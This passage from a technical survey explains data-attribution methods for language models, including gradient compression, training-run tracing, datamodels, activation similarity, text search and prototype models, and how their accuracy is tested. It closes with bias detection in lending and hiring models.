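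The random signs take up space too. Projecting the gradient of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs down to 4,096 numbers takes about 275 billion signs. LoGRA, the method in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), avoids this by using the same gradient structure as K-FAC. It projects the incoming activities to 64 numbers and the error signals to another 64, then multiplies them to get a 64-by-64 table. This takes 1.3 million random numbers. TrackStar, which Tyler Chang and colleagues introduced the same year, uses the same two-sided projection with changes meant for tracing facts.

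Too much compression can hide the examples that matter. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that cutting the dimensions 100-fold can shrink an example's influence on itself about 100-fold, while the influence of unrelated examples may shrink only about 10-fold. A real effect 20 times as large as the background would then be only twice as large.

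### LoRIF, step by step

A larger projection gives better scores but takes longer to read from disk. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, timed LoGRA on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using 233,000 training sequences and a batch of 1,000 queries. The search took 211 seconds, and 96% of that went on loading gradients. Their own method keeps the projection large and compresses the result again:

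1. Compute each training example's gradient once and project it on both sides, which leaves a table of numbers for each layer.
2. Replace each table with one column and one row whose products approximate it. A table of 64 by 64 has 4,096 numbers, while the column and row have 128.
3. Find the directions along which the training gradients are largest, and keep only those as a description of the curvature.
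4. For each batch of queries, load the columns and rows and score every training example.

Step 2 is exact for a table with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6), because that table equals the column (2, 3) times the row (1, 2). Real gradients fit less well, and in a 7-billion-parameter model, one column and one row captured 31% to 39% of a table's squared size. Even so, with the same amount of storage, Li and colleagues got better scores from a large table stored crudely than from a smaller one stored more precisely.

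Step 3 avoids a matrix that would take more than 80 gigabytes for a single layer of GPT2-small at the larger projection sizes. The score becomes

score = (1/λ) × [ q · g − Σ s/(s + λ) × (q · v)(g · v) ]

where each v is one of the directions kept, s is the sum of the squared training gradients along it, and λ is the damping. If s is 99 times λ, the formula removes 99% of the match between query and example along that direction. An example therefore gets little credit for resembling the query in ways that much of the training set does, and more for a resemblance that few other examples share.

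Step 2 alone cut the time from 211 seconds to 11, and step 3 cut it to 7. This thirtyfold speedup overstates the improvement, because at that projection size the cruder storage also lowered the method's agreement with actual retraining from 0.31 to 0.19, where 1 would be perfect. At roughly equal accuracy, a batch of 487 queries took 2.9 seconds instead of 16.4 and needed about a ninth of the storage.

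The largest test used Apertus-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, each cut to at most 512 tokens. With the faster of two settings, building the store took 186 hours on two GPUs. A batch of 1,000 queries then took under four minutes.

Those examples contain at most 1.9 billion tokens. K2-Horizon's pretraining used 15.1 trillion, about 7,800 times as many. At the same speed, the two GPUs would need about 165 years to build a store for that corpus, and each batch of queries would take 20 days. A company with 10,000 GPUs could build the store in under two weeks, so the main obstacle is money. However, nobody has shown that the scores would still be accurate at that scale. Chang and colleagues came closer to it when they used TrackStar to search 160 billion tokens of pretraining data, about 1% of K2-Horizon's total, for an 8-billion-parameter model.

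Storing gradients is becoming less of a problem. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) use EK-FAC's statistics and the training gradients to choose which directions to keep. They then store only the sign of each coordinate and one typical size per layer. For example, the coordinates (3, −1, 2, −2) become plus, minus, plus, minus and a size of 2. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this reduces a gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes. A developer still has to compute every gradient once, which took a quarter of a second per example with this method, including projection and storage.

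The size of the model a method runs on is a poor guide to how much training data the method can search. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several gradient methods on a model with 110 billion parameters, but each timing run scored only 512 training sequences.

### Training on the output instead

The influence formula, qᵀH⁻¹g, gives the same number if the query and the training example swap places. So a researcher can train the model briefly on its own output and measure how the loss on each training example changes.

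Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this in both directions. They take ten steps that make the output more likely and, separately, ten steps that make it less likely. They then rank training examples by the absolute difference in loss between the two altered models, largest first, so the ranking doesn't separate examples that raised the output's probability from those that lowered it.

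This method, DABGO, needs no training gradients, but every query requires two loss calculations for each training example. Calculating a loss takes roughly a third of the compute of training on the same text, so one query to a fully pretrained model could take about two-thirds as much compute as pretraining it. Berdoz and colleagues used small models trained on at most 230 million tokens, for which this is feasible.

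### Following the training run

All of these methods use the finished network, or a few versions of it. Another family follows an example's effect through training itself. When plain gradient descent takes a step on an example, the loss on a query falls by about

step size × (q · g)

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up this quantity over checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save during training. In the model that predicts a single number, m, suppose m is 4, the training example is 10 and the query is 8. The gradients are −6 and −4, so a step of size 0.1 on the training example should lower the query's loss by 2.4. The loss actually falls by 2.22, from 8 to 5.78.

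TracIn gives each step full credit, although later steps can shrink or magnify an example's effect. Methods based on unrolling account for this by multiplying the change by one factor for each later step:

effect of leaving z out of one step = step size × qᵀ (I − step size × H) … (I − step size × H) g

Each H is the Hessian for that step's batch, I is the identity matrix, and q is the query's gradient at the end of training. This effect is narrower than the leave-one-out effect because the example is removed from only one update. All other batches stay the same, including any later ones that contain the example again.

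Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, note that earlier versions of this formula assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers train nearly all current models with the AdamW optimiser. AdamW scales each parameter's step using running averages of its recent gradients, so leaving out an example also changes the size of later steps. AdamW-influence, a formula that includes this effect, agreed better with retraining. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Most of the remaining error comes from approximating curves with straight lines, and it accumulates over later steps. This suggests that examples from early in a long pretraining run would be the hardest to trace.

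SOURCE, which Juhan Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature as constant within each, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom's MAGIC (2025) instead makes the run exactly repeatable and differentiates through every step. This gives the exact rate at which that run's output changes with each example's weight, but estimating the effect of removing an example altogether still requires extrapolation. One backward replay covers every training example but only one query, and it takes at least as much computation as the training run. This may be reasonable for a short fine-tuning run, but hardly for pretraining.

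### Retraining on many subsets

With a small enough model, a researcher can skip the calculus and retrain. Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, start from many models trained on random subsets of the data. The researcher records each model's output on the query, then fits a linear regression:

predicted output = constant + the sum of w over the examples in the subset

Each example has a coefficient, w, and a penalty in the fit pushes most coefficients to zero. Without the penalty, and if every subset contains a random half of the data, w is close to the average output of models trained on the example minus the average output of models trained without it. Every model helps estimate every coefficient, and averaging smooths out chance differences between runs, so this is much more efficient than leaving out one example at a time.

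Datamodels also handle small sets of duplicates better than the leave-one-out effect does. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and a model scores 1 if it trained on either and 0 otherwise. The leave-one-out effect of each document is 0. Among the models used to fit the datamodel, those trained on the first document all score 1, and the rest score 0.5 on average because half of them trained on the second. So w is 0.5 for each document. But with ten copies, nearly every random half of the training data contains at least one, and w falls to about 0.002.

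Data Shapley, proposed by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou in 2019, estimates the Shapley values of training examples. It adds the examples one at a time in random orders, retraining the model as it goes. It counts an example's effect when added to small subsets as well as large ones, so each of the ten copies gets 0.1. Data Shapley usually measures how much an example improves overall test performance, which is useful for pricing data but doesn't explain a particular answer.

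Park and colleagues estimate that an accurate datamodel may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models, and they describe Shapley estimates as similarly prohibitive to compute. They designed TRAK to get comparable predictions with less than a hundredth of the compute. A later method, In-Run Data Shapley, avoids retraining by dividing credit among the training data within a single training run.

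### Similar activity inside the network

Someone investigating flattery in a chatbot wants to explain a general behaviour rather than one sentence. Gradient methods start from an exact output, and *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this biases them towards training examples with similar wording. The alternative is to represent the behaviour as a direction in the network's activity.

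Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, built such a direction for OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They wanted to explain changes that appeared during preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. Their method has three steps:

1. Take prompts that the model answers differently before and after the training. Feed both answers to the earlier version, average its activity over the words of each answer at one layer, and subtract the old answer's average from the new one's. The mean of these differences over 150 prompts is the behaviour's direction.
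2. Do the same for each training pair, subtracting the rejected answer's average activity from the accepted answer's.
3. Rank the training pairs by the cosine similarity between their differences and the behaviour's direction.

If the behaviour's direction is (1, 2), a training pair with a difference of (2, 4) scores 1, one with (2, −1) scores 0, and one with (−1, −2) scores −1. A pair with (0.2, 0.4) also scores 1, because cosine similarity ignores size. The score therefore ranks pairs by how closely their direction matches the behaviour's, but doesn't estimate how much any of them changed the model.

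Ranking all 378,341 preference pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for having another language model judge each pair. (A later section describes how Xiao and Aranguri retrained the model without the highest-ranked pairs, and the results.) The same comparison can also find behaviours nobody thought to look for. Xiao and Aranguri compared many user prompts with many training pairs and sorted the results into clusters. One cluster showed the model learning to put section titles in bold, and another to give longer replies to greetings.

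Kowal and colleagues connect this kind of ranking to influence functions. Their Concept Influence replaces the query's gradient with the gradient of the activity along a chosen direction, v, and keeps the Hessian. Two simplifications make it faster:

| Method | Score for a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | gradient of activity along v, times H⁻¹, times training gradient | 1,170 seconds |
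| Projection difference | v · (activity on the training answer − activity on the model's own answer) | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | v · activity on the training answer | 57 seconds |

The projection difference drops the Hessian and a term that measures whether a parameter change that alters the activity on the training example would also alter it on the test input. That term captures much of what an influence function is meant to measure, so the method gains its speed by assuming that every example's effect carries over equally well. The vector filter also ignores what the model would have written anyway. If a chatbot is already polite, polite training answers get high scores even though the chatbot has little left to learn from them.

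### Searching the text

Text search needs neither gradients nor activity. BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Apart from a correction for a document's length, each shared word contributes

rarity of the word × f × (k + 1) / (f + k)

where f is the number of times it appears in the document and k is a constant. With k = 1.5, ten appearances count only about 2.2 times as much as one. A document that mentions a rare drug once can therefore outrank one that repeats "medicine" on every line.

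OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. Within seconds, it can search the several trillion tokens used to train the institute's open models, which is far more data than any gradient method can handle.

Neither tool shows that a matching page caused the output. The page may be one of a thousand copies, or the model may have learned the fact from a page that worded it differently. Text search would also miss the number sequences that made a student model prefer owls, because they don't mention owls. But it can show whether a passage was in the training data, which people often want to know. For facts, it can also find text that measurably affects the model. On small models trained on Wikipedia abstracts, Berdoz and colleagues found that one extra training step on BM25's top result changed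 the probability of the model's output more than a step on any other method's top result.

### Models built to be traced

A developer who is willing to change the network can make attribution part of its design. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, do this with a design called PRISM, which replaces the last stage of an ordinary language model. Just before choosing a word, the model compares its activity, z, with thousands of learned patterns called prototypes. It keeps the closest few and writes z as their weighted sum plus a remainder:

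z = a1 × p1 + a2 × p2 + … + r

Each p is a prototype, each a is its similarity to z, and r is what the prototypes leave out. The output layer is linear, so every prototype adds a fixed set of scores to the possible next words. One prototype in the largest model is active after phrases such as "build a sense of", and it raises the scores of "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership".

Training pulls each prototype towards the model's activity on real training text, so a user can look up the passages closest to it. Influence scores also take much less compute, because within the prototype layer a training token directly affects only the few prototypes that were active on it, and a short record of these can replace the token's gradient. On a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, scoring from these records was 470 times faster than EK-FAC.

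PRISM's effect on accuracy depended on the training data. At 1.6 billion parameters, with 10 billion tokens of educational web text, PRISM averaged 49.0% on seven benchmarks and an ordinary model averaged 48.9%. With 10 billion tokens from another collection, PRISM averaged 47.3% and the ordinary model 49.7%, and PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to catch up. PRISM added only 1.7% more parameters and slowed training by only 2.7%.

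The more serious limitation is that PRISM has prototypes only at the output. They show which patterns favoured a word, but not how the earlier layers, which training examples also shape, came to activate those patterns. Ley and colleagues did not check the influence scores by retraining. They sharply reduced sexual content by suppressing 86 of the 16,384 prototypes, and describe this as effectively removing the impact of some of the training data. That claim is too strong, because they changed the output of a finished model and did not show what the model would have been like without the data.

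Other designs train a model to cite documents by an identifier, or give each source its own parameters so that a developer can switch the source off later. Separate parameters make removal much simpler, but the developer has to decide before training which sources to separate.

### The methods compared

| Approach | What it needs | What it estimates | Cost | Largest demonstrated scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
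| Compressed gradients (TRAK, LoGRA, TrackStar, LoRIF) | Trained network and training examples; ideally several networks for TRAK | Approximate influence score | One gradient per training example, then seconds or minutes per batch of queries | LoRIF: 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. TrackStar: 8 billion parameters, 160 billion pretraining tokens |
| Training on the output (DABGO) | Trained network and training examples | Change in each example's loss after training on the output | Two loss calculations per training example for every query | GPT-2-style model, 230 million tokens |
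| Following the run (TracIn, SOURCE, MAGIC) | Checkpoints, and for some methods a full record of the run | Effect of an example within one training run | From a few gradients per example (TracIn) to a replay of the run for every query (MAGIC) | AdamW-influence: 1 billion parameters |
| Retraining on subsets (datamodels, Data Shapley) | The means to train the model again and again | Average effect of adding an example to many different subsets | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of trained models | Datamodels: BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters |
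| Activation similarity | Activity on the training examples and on examples of the behaviour | Match between a training example and a behaviour | About $30 for 378,341 preference pairs | 7 billion parameters, 378,341 preference pairs |
| Text search (BM25, OLMoTrace) | Searchable copy of the training text | Shared wording | One index, then seconds per query | OLMoTrace: several trillion tokens |
| Prototype models (PRISM) | A network trained with prototypes | Influence through the output layer's prototypes | Slightly slower training and sometimes lower accuracy | Training: 1.6 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens. Influence scores: 124 million parameters |

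## How accurate estimates of data influence are

A method that can search trillions of tokens may still return the wrong documents. Its results are hard to check because researchers rarely know which examples shaped an output. They rely on several proxies instead, and each can make a method look more or less accurate than it is.

### Ways to check a score

The most direct way to check an estimate is to retrain the model without one example and compare the change in output with the estimate. But chance differences between training runs are much larger than most of these effects, so an estimate that is exactly right about the average effect could still look useless when compared with a single retrained model.

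Removing many examples at once produces larger changes. The linear datamodelling score, which Park and colleagues used to test TRAK, starts from random subsets of the training data, with a model trained on each. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its examples' attribution scores. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the models' actual outputs on the query. Suppose examples A, B, C and D have attribution scores of 5, 3, 1 and −2, where a positive score means that the example makes the answer more likely:

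| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Probability of the answer after training | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| B, C | 4 | 2 | 0.35 | 3 |
| A, D | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 2 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 |

Two subsets are each one place out, so the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (0² + 1² + 1² + 0²) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8

A real test uses many more subsets and averages the result over queries.

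Only the order matters here, so multiplying every attribution score by ten would not change the result. A method could also give all ten copies of a duplicated document a score of zero with almost no effect on its result, even if deleting them all would change the model's answer, because nearly every random half of the data contains at least one copy.

Another check uses counterfactual retraining. Researchers remove the examples that a method ranks highest, train the model again, and compare the damage with that from removing random examples. This check is useful to developers who plan to delete data. But copies further down the list may preserve the behaviour being traced, and removing generally useful text can damage many behaviours at once. Redundancy also undermines the reverse test, which adds top-ranked data. When Heo and colleagues chose fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter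 Llama model, standard influence scores did worse than random selection. Their method, which corrects for overlap between examples, beat the earlier attribution methods on five of seven tasks.

Researchers can also take examples known to have a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and count how many appear at the top of the ranking. This method counts any other example ranked there as an error, even if it contributed to the behaviour.

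Retraining large models takes too much compute, so some tests compare one estimate with another. Heo and colleagues tested their one-bit gradients on models with up to 32 billion parameters by measuring agreement with EK-FAC's rankings. On the much smaller GPT-2, they found that settings that agreed more closely with EK-FAC near the top of the ranking also predicted the results of retraining better, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This is a good reason to use agreement with EK-FAC to compare compression methods, but such agreement can't reveal EK-FAC's own errors on large models.

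### Training with and without a pattern

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, combined retraining with recovery. They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that carried the pattern:

- **"There" with a quantifier:** English allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars".
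- **Reflexives:** a boy hurts "himself", not "herself".
- **Question words:** "which girls ran?" is a question, but "which ran girls?" is not.
- **Negative polarity items:** "anymore" needs a negative or similar context, so "I'm playing anymore" is wrong in standard English.

They did the same for facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. The first collection covered few of these facts, so they trained another pair of models on Wikipedia. A test item counted as depending on the removed data if the full model ranked the right version higher and the reduced model did not.

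For each of these items, the team scored a sample of about five million training sentences with K-FAC, TrackStar and GradSim, which compares gradients without correcting for curvature. They scored every sentence twice, once for the correct version of the item and once for an incorrect one, and ranked sentences by the difference. A sentence about injured boys should have a similar influence on "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", so the subtraction largely removes it. The results below are for the largest models:

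| Removed data | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Items that depended on it | Best recovery in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 51% |
| Question words | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 50% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 30% |
| Facts, licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 26% |

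K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. GradSim was the weakest overall. Even the low figures are far better than chance. In the licensed text, the team removed an average of about 8,000 sentences per fact, so ten sentences drawn at random from five million would rarely include one of them.

The right answers in this test are uncertain. Without the relevant sentences, the model trained on licensed text lost 52 facts but gained 30 that the full model had got wrong. To explain the gains, Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing "Warsaw" takes away a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Chance probably contributed too, since each comparison used one run per model, with the data in different orders. Some of the 52 lost facts may therefore not have depended on the removed sentences, in which case no method could trace them correctly.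 The grammar labels were also imperfect. In a hand check of 100 sentences, only 62% of those the filter had marked as containing the question-word pattern actually contained it, compared with 93% for "there" with a quantifier.

BM25, the text-search formula, recovered 100% of the reflexive cases, matched the best influence method on question words and did worse on everything else. Its perfect score on reflexives was almost guaranteed because the two versions of each item differ only in a word such as "himself", and the team had identified the reflexive sentences by searching for those same words.

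The subtraction also gave the influence methods information they usually wouldn't have. A developer investigating a bad answer may not know what the closest good answer would have been, and many answers differ from a good one by more than a word. Ranking by the correct version alone gave similar results for "there" with a quantifier, question words and facts, but it found far fewer of the right sentences for reflexives and negative polarity items. The team had also removed exact duplicates from the licensed text, which made tracing easier than it would be in data full of copies.

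### Near misses that may be real causes

Most of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the exact grammatical pattern were still related to it. K-FAC might select a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee for a reflexive item, since "his" also has to match "boy", or a sentence with a negation but no word like "anymore" for a negative polarity item. Ranking these sentences highly would be a mistake only if they had not helped the model learn the pattern, which a recovery test cannot determine.

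*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, from October 2026, tested this by retraining. The researchers trained small models (67 million parameters) on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they ranked the sentences by influence, used hand-written rules to discard those that contained the pattern, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They retrained from the same starting weights with the same data order. As a control, they removed 60,000 other sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequency.

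Removing the top-ranked sentences lowered accuracy more for every pattern and with all five sets of starting weights. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another pattern's. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less, as did removing 60,000 random direct examples for the five patterns that had enough of them.

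In one typical indirect sentence, some television personalities portray themselves. This sentence was among the evidence for a harder pattern, in which a relative clause separates a reflexive from the noun it refers to. It has no relative clause, but it still shows that "themselves" goes with a plural subject.

This is strong evidence that many near misses in grammar had a real effect as a group, but it doesn't show that each of the 60,000 sentences mattered. The largest losses also tended to be on patterns the models had barely learned, where removing data may only have changed how they responded to the test's wording. The researchers did not check by hand how many direct examples their rules had missed.

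For facts, it is harder to judge whether a partly matching sentence influenced the model. In the Wikipedia model, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained both names in the fact, while 66% contained just one. A sentence that mentions France without Paris can still make "France" a more likely answer to questions about countries. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which removing every sentence with both names only partly stopped a model from learning the fact, so sentences with just one name probably contribute.

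Others look more like errors. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as a dateline with only Buenos Aires and a date. The team traces this to a step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight. Some other sentences expressed the right relation about the wrong country, or contained a phrase like "capital of" with neither name. The team did not retrain the model without each kind of sentence separately, which would show which kinds matter.

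### Fact tracing and text search

According to Sindlinger and colleagues, two earlier studies from 2025 found the same difficulty with facts in larger models. Tyler Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at retrieving text that states a given fact. Laura Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and found that documents supporting the fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

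In the newer study, BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, which seems to contradict the first result, but much of the gap comes from subtracting the score for a wrong answer. If the correct and wrong versions differ only in "France" and "Germany", the subtraction cancels "Paris" and leaves a search for "France". Ranking sentences by the correct version alone improved BM25 substantially.

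The larger problem is that these tests give credit for finding text that states the fact, which may not be the text that taught it to the model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* points out that the two can differ, and that researchers have no developed theory of what else should help a model learn a fact, so they can't easily tell a surprising cause from noise. Grammar is a better testing ground because linguists can explain why one construction should support another.

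Text search is the better tool for finding a source for a model's claim, because it can find pages that state the claim. Influence scores are in principle better suited to finding which training data changed the model, but their practical advantage on facts is unproven, and BM25, a text search method, did better in the small-model tests by Berdoz and colleagues.

### Errors that build up during training

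Methods that follow the training run are easier to check, because they estimate the effect of leaving an example out of a single step. A researcher can replay the run without the example at that step and keep everything else fixed, which avoids most of the random variation. Deng and colleagues used such replays to divide the error in these methods into three parts: a mismatch between the formula and the real optimiser, the linear approximation, and a minor part from rounding and small hardware irregularities.

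After the AdamW-influence formula corrects the mismatch, the remaining error grows with the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and with the number of steps remaining. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates' rank correlation with the replayed results was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but 0.21 at 0.001. For GPT-2, it stayed between 0.73 and 0.84 across the three rates tested.

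Even at a high learning rate, the estimates are more accurate when fewer training steps remain after an example is used. For examples used near the end of the digit classifiers' training, the method ranked the members of each batch almost perfectly. Attributions to the last part of a short fine-tuning run are therefore the most believable. The largest model tested had 1 billion parameters and was only fine-tuned, so the errors over a full pretraining run are unknown.

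Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates how large the error in each example's influence score is likely to be, without any retraining. On digit classifiers, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. If the formula works as well on language models, users could discard the least reliable scores.

Predicting an example's effect fewer training steps ahead sometimes works better. In an experiment that used the scores to choose training data during a run, the best distance was 5 steps ahead at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001, and 25 at 0.0001. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but also accumulates more error.

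### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Influence scores predict the effect of slightly changing a training example's weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores also predict the effect of larger changes to the same examples. They fine-tuned four open-weight models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters and studied whether each model declined to answer questions that have no known answer. They used EK-FAC to estimate which examples most encouraged this behaviour and which most discouraged it. They then deleted the chosen examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, changing 2.5% of the fine-tuning data at a time.

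Deleting or doubling the examples had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and other weights produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the examples worked far better. Keeping each question but replacing the response with a refusal to guess made the models decline more often, and replacing it with a response that encouraged answering made them decline less often. Rewriting random examples generally had a smaller effect.

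Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the 7-billion-parameter model. These are its scores on one of their tests of harmful requests, where higher is safer and the unmodified model scored 0.792:

| Change | Examples predicted to encourage refusal | Examples predicted to discourage refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
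| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Doubling the weight of the supposedly encouraging examples lowered the score slightly, when it should have raised it. Rewriting examples had large effects, but the choice of examples mattered much more when rewriting them to refuse than to comply. Rewriting random examples to comply did almost as much damage on this test as rewriting the top-ranked ones. But rewriting examples to refuse lowered the score on a test of harmless requests that look dangerous from 0.516 to 0.252.

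A simple calculation explains why the three changes can differ so much. Suppose an example pushes the model towards refusal by 0.1. Deleting it takes away 0.1 and doubling it adds 0.1, but replacing its response with one that pushes by −3 changes the total by 3.1. The new response supplies most of the effect. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting does not test the influence score's own prediction, since it changes the example's gradient. Their results support using influence to find questions where a new response would be effective, which is valuable to someone repairing a model. But they give no support to the claim that the original responses caused the behaviour. (A later section describes attempts to remove harmful advice from training data.)

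### What a ranked list supports

A ranked list of influential training examples is most useful for suggesting which kinds of data matter. If sentences with negations often rank high for a grammatical pattern, a developer can remove a large group of them, retrain a small model, and compare the damage with the effect of removing similar sentences at random. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites evidence that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways. Small models are still an imperfect guide to larger ones, which Grosse and colleagues found were influenced by texts that shared less wording with the query.

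A single document's position on the list is much less reliable. Sindlinger and colleagues compared ways of running EK-FAC and K-FAC on 16 items per pattern. Processing queries in compressed batches, as Grosse and colleagues did, produced rankings that correlated only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from storing compressed training gradients. Yet the batch method's top tens recovered at most 6 percentage points less of the relevant data than the best alternative's. A change of method could therefore alter which authors top the list without changing the conclusion about which kind of sentence mattered.

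That is a serious problem for a scheme that pays authors by influence score. For facts in the Wikipedia model, at best about a quarter of the top ten sentences linked the two names. The people who wrote the other sentences may have helped teach the fact, but nobody has measured how much. The payments would also depend on a technical choice that no author could see. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

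A high influence score is not enough evidence to blame one document for a harmful answer. Finding the answer's exact wording in the document would show that the model could have copied it. To show that the answer depended on the document, a developer would have to train the model several times without it and find a difference larger than the usual variation between training runs.

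## Detecting bias and explaining decisions about people

A lender might delete the sex and race columns before training to keep its network from treating applicants differently by sex or race. Attribution methods then have no sex or race input to score, but the network may still treat the groups differently based on the remaining columns.

### Proxies for a deleted attribute

A proxy is an input that stands in for another. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) mentions the best-known example, the ZIP code, which can stand in for race in highly segregated areas. Most proxies are weaker, but several together can identify a person's group more accurately than one alone. Suppose applicants belong to two equally large groups, and each of several yes-or-no inputs matches an applicant's group 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority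 vote of three such inputs identifies the group 78% of the time, and a vote of fifteen identifies it 95% of the time.

A non-linear model can even use inputs that are individually no guide to the group at all. Take 400 past applicants, half from group A and half from group B:

| Lives south of the river | Has a prepaid phone | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80 | 20 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 80 |
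| No | Yes | 20 | 80 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 20 |

In each group, half the people live south of the river and half have a prepaid phone. But of the 200 people for whom exactly one of these is true, 160 belong to group B. The two-unit network from earlier, h1 − 2 × h2, outputs 1 for these 200 people and 0 for everyone else.

Suppose that past loan officers approved everyone in group A and refused everyone in group B. A network that learns to copy their decisions from only the address and the phone does best by refusing those 200 people, who make up 80% of group B and 20% of group A. A linear score could not do this, and an auditor who checked each input's correlation with the group would find no correlation.

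Deleting the proxies as well is rarely practical, because almost any useful fact about a person correlates with membership in some group, and many of those facts also help predict repayment for legitimate reasons.

### Comparing outcomes

The simplest test for bias compares how often the model refuses each group. In the example, the gap between 80% and 20% is obvious whatever inputs the network uses. A gap does not prove unfair treatment, since the groups may differ in income or debt. Comparing only the people who would have repaid is fairer, but a lender seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

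Paired applications avoid this problem. An auditor submits the same application twice, changing only the applicant's race or sex, and compares the decisions. Any consistent difference must come from that change. But a paired test finds nothing in the river example, because the network has no input for the group and so gives both versions the same answer. The auditor would have to change the proxies too, and would first need to know what they are.

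Each test can therefore miss what the other finds. Huang and Grote point out that a model may perform similarly across groups and still discriminate against an individual. If it rejects ten women because of their sex and accepts ten others for the same reason, the overall acceptance rate for women stays the same. They also describe a model that rejects an applicant and would still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. Changing one attribute at a time would miss this. Testing every combination requires seven changes for three yes-or-no attributes and 1,023 for ten.

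Inspecting explanations is a much weaker way to look for bias. For someone in the example who lives south of the river and has a contract phone, SHAP attributes the whole refusal to the address when the baseline is someone with neither characteristic. This describes the calculation correctly but doesn't show that the rule mainly affects group B. A developer can also deliberately build a biased classifier whose LIME and SHAP explanations make it look fair.

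Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to which group, and privacy law restricts the use of such data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, eased this restriction in July 2026. The EU's AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends that permission to the organisations that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

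### Hiring experiments on language models

Paired tests suit language models because a model that screens job applicants reads the whole résumé, including the name. In a 2003 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés that used names to signal race. Karvonen and Marks applied the same idea to seven language models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025).

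They started with 120 real résumés from information technology, dropped the nine longest, and changed the names to signal a Black or white, male or female candidate. The model had to decide whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. Earlier studies had found that such instructions removed the bias, and they did in the simple version of the test, where four open-weight models each showed racial gaps in interview rates of less than about two percentage points.

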